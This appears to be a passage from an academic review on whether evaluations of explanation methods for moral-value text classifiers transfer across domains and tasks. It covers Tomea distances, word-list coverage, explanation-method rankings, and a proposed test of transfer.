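Finding a hidden word is easier than explaining an ordinary decision. Karvonen and colleagues collected unexpected behaviour from real conversations and tested its causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and a tool that answers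 questions about activations did not improve its predictions over reading the conversation alone.

The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that worked. The test may understate the tools' value because Opus could often guess the causes from the conversation alone.

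Karvonen and colleagues also question how much these tools help generate hypotheses. They report that Opus, given a description of the behaviour, could guess the cause in all four published case studies, including the faulty training data behind Claude's Russian replies. This weakens the claim that only the tool could have found that fault, although people who already knew the answer wrote the descriptions.

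Newer work tries to make the descriptions more accurate. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, propose a training signal that limits the growth of invented details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks separately whether each claim is true of the activation, but does not examine how the model later uses that activation.

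Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, come closer to testing explanations. One of their tasks is to use the descriptions to tell whether a hint misled the model. Performance on all their tasks improved early in training but got worse on some with further training, so optimising reconstruction for longer doesn't reliably produce better explanations.

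If a description of a moral classifier's decision mentions the senator's party, the evaluator has reason to change the party in the tweet and ask for the label again. This test takes seconds and also works on closed models, whose activations the evaluator can't see.

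## Whether findings from moral classifiers hold for other tasks

A study of moral classifiers may offer a procedure, a ranking of explanation methods, or a conclusion that one model is more interpretable than another. Each needs its own evidence before it is applied to another task. Deleting words and asking people to guess labels work much the same way for hate speech as for moral values, but the same test may favour a different explanation method for hate speech. A conclusion about a model is the least likely to carry over, because it also depends on the training data, the explanation method and the readers. The Delft study's conclusion about BERT was poorly supported even for the tweets it covered.

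A finding that doesn't hold from one set of moral tweets to another is unlikely to hold for a different task, so it makes sense to start with transfer between moral domains.

### Comparing word lists across domains

Liscio and colleagues built a method called Tomea, from the Greek for "domain", to compare what a classifier learns about morality from different sets of tweets. They used the seven domains of the Twitter corpus and trained one BERT model for each. Tomea then works as follows:

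1. Run SHAP on every tweet in a domain to get each word's influence on each moral label.
2. Reduce words to their basic forms and add up the influence of each form. This gives a word list for every label in every domain, 70 lists in all.
3. Rescale each list so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. For each label, compare the lists from two domains, using only the n words that appear in both.

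If word i has the score aᵢ in one domain and bᵢ in the other, the distance for that label is

m = √[ Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² ] / n

The overall distance between the domains combines the ten labels:

d = √( m₁² + m₂² + … + m₁₀² )

For All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter, the ten label distances (multiplied by 100) range from 1.10 for purity to 1.85 for subversion, and d is 4.64, one of the smallest values in the study. The largest d, 6.84, is between All Lives Matter and the hateful and offensive tweets.

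The word lists also suggest what the differences are. "Equality" had a strong influence on fairness in both the All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter tweets, with scores of 21.9 and 27.7. "Treason" scored 24.6 for betrayal in the Black Lives Matter tweets but only 2.6 in the All Lives Matter tweets. For subversion, "mayhem" and "overthrow" ranked high in one domain, while "defiance" and "encourage" ranked high in the other. Liscio and colleagues present these as illustrations and warn that they might change with other data. Some are based on very few tweets. "Embarrassing" scored 27.2 for degradation in the Baltimore tweets, but only 28 of those 5,593 tweets are labeled as degradation.

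Two choices in the method make the distances harder to interpret. The first is adding up a word's scores, which favours common words. This made unrelated explanation methods look alike in the comparison by Agiollo and colleagues, and it could do the same for two domains. The second is dividing by n. If the scores typically differ by s per word, the square root in the formula is about s√n, so m is about s/√n. A pair of domains with 4,000 shared words then gets half the distance of a pair with 1,000, even if the classifiers disagree just as much about each word. Liscio and colleagues chose this to give smaller distances to domains that share more vocabulary. But counting shared words doesn't require a classifier or SHAP, and comparing the distances with that count would show how much the explanations add.

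### What people saw in the lists

To check the distances, Liscio and colleagues showed crowd workers the ten most influential words for one label in each of three domains. The workers rated on a six-point scale whether the first domain was more like the second or the third. Each of the 1,050 comparisons received three answers, from a total of 159 workers who had passed the attention checks.

The average rank correlation between the workers' answers and Tomea's distances was 0.4. It varied little between domains (0.31 to 0.50) but a great deal between labels:

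| Label | Correlation | Label | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.74 | Degradation | 0.35 |
| Betrayal | 0.63 | Care | 0.34 |
| Harm | 0.57 | Cheating | 0.23 |
| Loyalty | 0.52 | Authority | 0.20 |
| Subversion | 0.51 | Purity | −0.05 |

Rarity explains little of this pattern, since the correlation between a label's frequency and its score in the table was only 0.24. Liscio and colleagues suggest that some labels are harder to recognize in text, or differ less between domains.

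The 105 comparisons for each label are not independent, because they all come from seven word lists, and one odd list affects 45 of them. The hateful tweets include only four labelled fairness, so their fairness list may be mostly noise, which could easily make it differ from the rest in both people's judgments and Tomea's scores.

The workers never saw the tweets or the classifiers' labels, so their answers show that Tomea's distances roughly match the impression people get from the top of the same lists, not that BERT relied on those words. For purity, a social scientist who used Tomea to judge which domains are alike would get an answer unrelated to what readers see in the lists.

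### Distance and accuracy in other domains

Tomea's most impressive result is a correlation of −0.79 between the distance and a model's macro F1 in another domain. If this held generally, a researcher could use explanations to predict where a classifier will fail.

The relationship did not hold in two domains, Baltimore and the hateful tweets, where the correlations were positive (0.43 and 0.31). Liscio and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of moral labels there. But these domains also account for much of the overall correlation of −0.79, because they are far from most of the others and were hard for every model. On the hateful tweets, every model trained on another domain scored between 0.11 and 0.13, whatever the distance. Without these two domains, the published figures give a correlation of only about −0.31, over 20 combinations of model and domain instead of 42.

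The term "out-of-domain" is also misleading. According to the paper's appendix, Liscio and colleagues trained each model on the other six domains and then on 90% of its own. They tested its out-of-domain performance on those same six domains, so the model had apparently already seen the tweets. This would explain why, in all seven domains, the best model from another domain scored higher than the domain's own model did on held-out tweets. For Hurricane Sandy, the best outside model scored 0.72 and the domain's own model scored 0.54.

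The correlation is therefore evidence about how much a model retains of its earlier training after it is trained on another domain. Retention may be related to how well the model would do on an unfamiliar domain, but testing this would require leaving the target domain out of training completely.

### A transparent word list in a text game

A classifier can remain transparent but become nearly useless when applied to a different task. In *NLP and reinforcement learning to generate morally aligned text*, a student project at Delft, De Leeuw (2023) tested MoralStrength on actions in a text-based game. MoralStrength is a list of about 1,000 words that people rated for how strongly they express each moral foundation. It had performed well on the Twitter corpus in earlier work.

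Five students labelled just over a hundred morally significant actions in a game called *Suspect*. MoralStrength found moral content in only 31.6% of them.

| Foundation | Students | MoralStrength |
|---|---|---|
| Care and harm | 62.4% | 22.2% |
| Authority and subversion | 48.7% | 1.7% |
| Purity and degradation | 35.1% | 6.8% |
| Fairness and cheating | 28.2% | 0.8% |
| Loyalty and betrayal | 12.0% | 0.8% |

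The comparison shows that a word list can have very poor coverage outside the kind of text its makers had in mind. It doesn't show that a less transparent model would have done better, because it used labels from non-expert students in place of a neural network that had given inconsistent results. Most of the missed actions contain no listed word, or none with a strong enough score. This explanation for the misses is faithful and easy to understand, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether the action was moral.

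In *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared three versions of the Moral Foundations Dictionary and found that 89.5% of the words in the largest appear in neither of the others. One version links "father" with authority and "mother" with care. They point out that sentiment dictionaries have similar problems, since these also have a fixed vocabulary, ignore context, and vary in accuracy with the source of the text. The finding about moral word lists therefore probably extends to other tasks. Any classifier that depends on a fixed list is likely to lose accuracy in a new domain, even though its explanations remain correct.

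### Which classifier wins in a new domain

Fine-tuned models have a milder version of the same problem. *MoVa*, by Chen and colleagues, covers 16 datasets and four theories of morals or values. The fine-tuned model Mformer beat a prompted GPT-4o mini on the kinds of text Mformer was trained on. The paper also compared them on four datasets from other sources, including moral arguments and short descriptions of wrongdoing, and GPT-4o mini was significantly better on three.

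More training data did not clearly solve the problem. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on up to 30,000 of Mformer's training examples. Small amounts of fine-tuning often made it worse on the new datasets. Even when they used all 30,000 examples for fine-tuning, the original model still had the best score in 12 of 20 combinations of dataset and moral foundation.

If the most accurate model changes with the domain, a conclusion that ties interpretability to accuracy is likely to change too. Constantinescu and colleagues' reasoning would make a fine-tuned model the more interpretable choice on tweets but the less interpretable one on arguments, even though the model and its explanations were the same. Chen and colleagues measured only accuracy, so they did not test whether the model's explanations would be worse on arguments.

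Their work also raises a problem for explaining classifiers that assign several labels. Asking the model about all the foundations at once, rather than separately, raised F1 on Reddit comments from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for purity. When the researchers went back to separate questions but told the model which other foundations it had predicted, they recovered most of the benefit, with gains of 0.09 to 0.29. The model apparently uses one label as evidence for another. A word such as "cheated" could then affect the betrayal label only through the cheating label, and a test that deletes the word would not distinguish this from a direct effect. The problem should arise in any task where labels tend to occur together.

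### Domains and annotators change together

Moral classifiers also learn from particular people. Ren and colleagues tested two versions of their annotator layer for BERT. The simpler one learns only three numbers per person, which raise or lower that person's scores for virtue, vice and absent. The larger one, which lets each person weigh the content of the tweet differently, improved macro F1 for individual labels more than twice as much as the simpler one did.

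The larger layer helped most where people disagree most. For the virtue and vice labels, it improved F1 by about 20 points for authority and 19 for purity, but by only 7 for fairness. But the model with this layer did worse than ordinary BERT when Ren and colleagues averaged its predictions over all annotators and compared them with the merged labels. Which classifier is better therefore depends on whose labels count as correct, even on the same tweets.

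They also found that the annotators fell into groups that had labelled different tweets, and some never labelled a tweet in common. This makes it harder to compare domains. If one group labelled most of the Black Lives Matter tweets and another most of the All Lives Matter tweets, the different scores for "treason" could reflect the annotators rather than how people use the word. The grouping may also have helped the larger layer, because an annotator's identity can reveal a tweet's topic.

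A researcher could separate the effect of the annotators from the effect of the texts by having the same people label a few hundred tweets from every domain. Comparisons between moral values and, say, hate speech have the same problem, because a new task nearly always brings new annotators as well as new texts.

### Ranking explanation methods across tasks

Evidence about explanation methods comes mostly from tasks other than moral classification. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared methods on sentence pairs, film reviews and the sentiment of tweets. For each task, they trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network five times each.

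They scored five properties: overlap with words people marked, the performance lost when the top words are masked, how well the explanation predicts the classifier's confidence, and two kinds of consistency. The consistency tests measure whether explanations are similar when the network's internal activations are similar, either for two models on one text or for one model on two texts. The table gives the average of the five scores for some of the methods, on a scale from 0 to 1.

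| Task and model | Random | LIME | Occlusion | Gradient times input, length | Gradient times input, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, BERT | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Sentence pairs, convolutional | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Sentence pairs, LSTM | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Film reviews, convolutional | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
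| Film reviews, LSTM | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Tweets, BERT | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Tweets, convolutional | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Tweets, LSTM | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.44 |

Occlusion works like leave-one-out but uses a neutral value instead of the mask. The choice between length and average matters as much here as it did with planted cues.

A gradient method came first or second in all nine rows of the full comparison, so part of the ranking carried over to other tasks. LIME was much less consistent, as it was the best method for BERT on sentence pairs but worse than random for the LSTM on film reviews. However, that LSTM had an F1 of only 0.57 on a task with two labels, so its explanations may have looked poor because the classifier itself was poor.

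The average also mixes plausibility with faithfulness. Atanasova and colleagues report that gradient methods did best on the masking test too, which makes the result more convincing. But they found no clear relation between faithfulness and agreement with people, so someone who cares about only one of these properties should look at that one separately.

### Stable rankings that contradict each other

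The best recent evidence for stability comes from *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), which applied 13 explanation methods to four models that read scanned documents such as letters, forms and receipts. The study used eight datasets and 17 measures across three tasks (classifying a document, labelling the items in it and answering questions about it). The methods ranked similarly from task to task. Several measures of faithfulness, including versions of AOPC and sufficiency, also gave much the same ranking.

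However, many of the differences were not statistically significant, and two measures, infidelity and monotonicity, hardly distinguished the methods. Similar rankings are also less impressive when the models and settings stay largely the same. The three tasks all involve scanned documents and transformers, so they are closer to one another than tweets are to film reviews.

The ranking of methods is nearly the reverse of the one in the earlier study. Occlusion did best overall in DocXEval, and simple gradient methods, including gradient times input, were among the worst. In Atanasova and colleagues' results, occlusion did worse than random for two of the three film review classifiers.

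Part of this conflict probably arises because Saifullah and colleagues added up the numbers for each word instead of using their vector length. For gradient times input, adding corresponds to the "average" column in the table above, where the method also did badly. It did well with the length. The studies also use different criteria. DocXEval's overall assessment includes how concise and stable an explanation is, while Atanasova and colleagues include overlap with human marks. For occlusion, DocXEval hid eight tokens at a time instead of one.

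Each study found a fairly stable ranking of methods across its own tasks, but the two rankings conflict, which suggests that the settings and measures can matter at least as much as the task. The task still matters in some comparisons. In Recursive ROAR, Integrated Gradients went from the best method shown to worse than random when the task changed. An evaluator who relies on a ranking from another study should at least use the settings that produced it.

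Even when evaluations agree on a ranking, highly ranked methods can differ on what a model relies on. Saifullah and colleagues applied two methods that had both ranked near the top to one document classifier. Attention indicated that the model relied mostly on the image of the page, which contained up to 80% of the most important features, while Integrated Gradients gave more importance to the text.

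Vashishth and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, found that changing the attention weights in recurrent networks had little effect when the input was a single text, but much more when the network compared two texts or translated one. Moral classification takes a single text as input, so good results for attention on sentence pairs are weak evidence about an LSTM that labels tweets.

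The scores can also be misleading when the domain changes. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency were often better on unfamiliar domains than on the training domain. Removing words may simply affect a classifier's predictions more in unfamiliar text, so they don't conclude that explanations are more faithful there. They recommend comparing each score with that of a random ranking from the same domain.

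### Traits that limit transfer

The subject of morality may matter less than four traits of the data, each of which other tasks share.

| Trait | Effect on an evaluation | Tasks that often share it |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed labels | The classifier, and so its explanations, depends on who labelled the texts | Hate speech, offensive language, emotions |
| Rare labels | Results for some labels rest on a handful of texts | Hate speech, legal articles, medical codes |
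| Strong keyword cues | Word-based explanations look better than they would on indirect language | Sentiment, news topics, hate speech found by keyword search |
| Several labels per text | Each label needs its own explanation, and one label may affect another | Legal articles, emotions, human values |

Hate speech detection is probably the task most similar to moral classification, although many hate speech datasets give each post only one label. Even so, findings from one task may not hold for the other. When Vargas and colleagues used the same comments for both tasks and trained classifiers to attend to words that people had marked, comprehensiveness fell slightly for hate speech but rose for moral classification.

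Sentence-pair tasks are a poor match for moral classification because each pair has only one label, which depends on how the two sentences relate and which annotators mostly agree on. Film reviews share keyword cues with moral tweets but are much longer, at about 835 tokens each in the study by Atanasova and colleagues, so many words can be removed and still leave a classifier enough evidence. Of the three tasks in that study, tweet sentiment is the best guide to moral tweets because the texts are short and emotional words matter. But each tweet has a single label, and about half its words are in the human rationale.

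Rare labels make it hard to check whether findings transfer, even within the Twitter corpus. The hateful domain has only four fairness tweets, so with any explanation method, an evaluator would need to collect more to tell whether a finding about fairness holds there.

### A test that could refute transfer

Suppose an evaluator has found that the length of gradient times input identifies the words a moral label depends on better than LIME does. The claim to test is that this also holds for BERT classifiers of other short texts with disputed labels. A convincing test could work like this:

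1. Choose five target tasks before seeing any results, such as hate speech, emotions, sarcasm, tweet sentiment and personal values. Add one contrasting task with agreed labels, such as news topics.
2. Fix the model, the settings of both methods, the number of words to remove and the number of texts. Fine-tune every classifier with random masking, so that missing words are not unfamiliar to it.
3. Keep the test texts out of all earlier training, and train five classifiers per task to see how much the result varies between runs.
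4. For each method, measure how much further the score falls when its top words are masked than when the same number of random words are masked. Then subtract LIME's result from the gradient method's.
5. Report the difference for each task with a 95% interval, and draw extra texts for rare labels so that they get their own results.

The claim fails if the interval for any of the five target tasks lies entirely on LIME's side. If the intervals include zero, the test is inconclusive. With fewer than about five tasks, a win for the gradient method on every task would be weak evidence for the claim. If the better method varied at random from task to task, the gradient method would win all five with a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%. With three tasks, the probability would be 1 in 8.

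Before testing a ranking on other tasks, the evaluator can run a test that takes less work, leaving out one Twitter domain at a time. If the ranking changes between the Hurricane Sandy tweets and the 2016 election tweets, it isn't worth testing on other tasks.

The procedure could give a clear winner on every task and still be wrong, so it needs a separate check. The evaluator can plant a word that determines the label in each target task and confirm that the classifier uses it. If masking the planted word doesn't lower the score more than masking random words does, the procedure doesn't work for that task, and the evaluator should ignore its ranking for that task.

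Testing the claim that BERT is more interpretable than an LSTM requires human participants. On each task, they would predict the labels each model assigns, using equal numbers of examples that the model classified correctly and incorrectly. One group would do this without seeing explanations. The claim would fail if, on any target task, explanations improved people's predictions of the LSTM's labels more than their predictions of BERT's, by more than chance could explain.

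The contrasting task helps to explain the result. If the gradient method does better on hate speech and emotions but worse on news topics, disputed labels may be part of the reason. If it does better on every task, the finding may have little to do with moral language.
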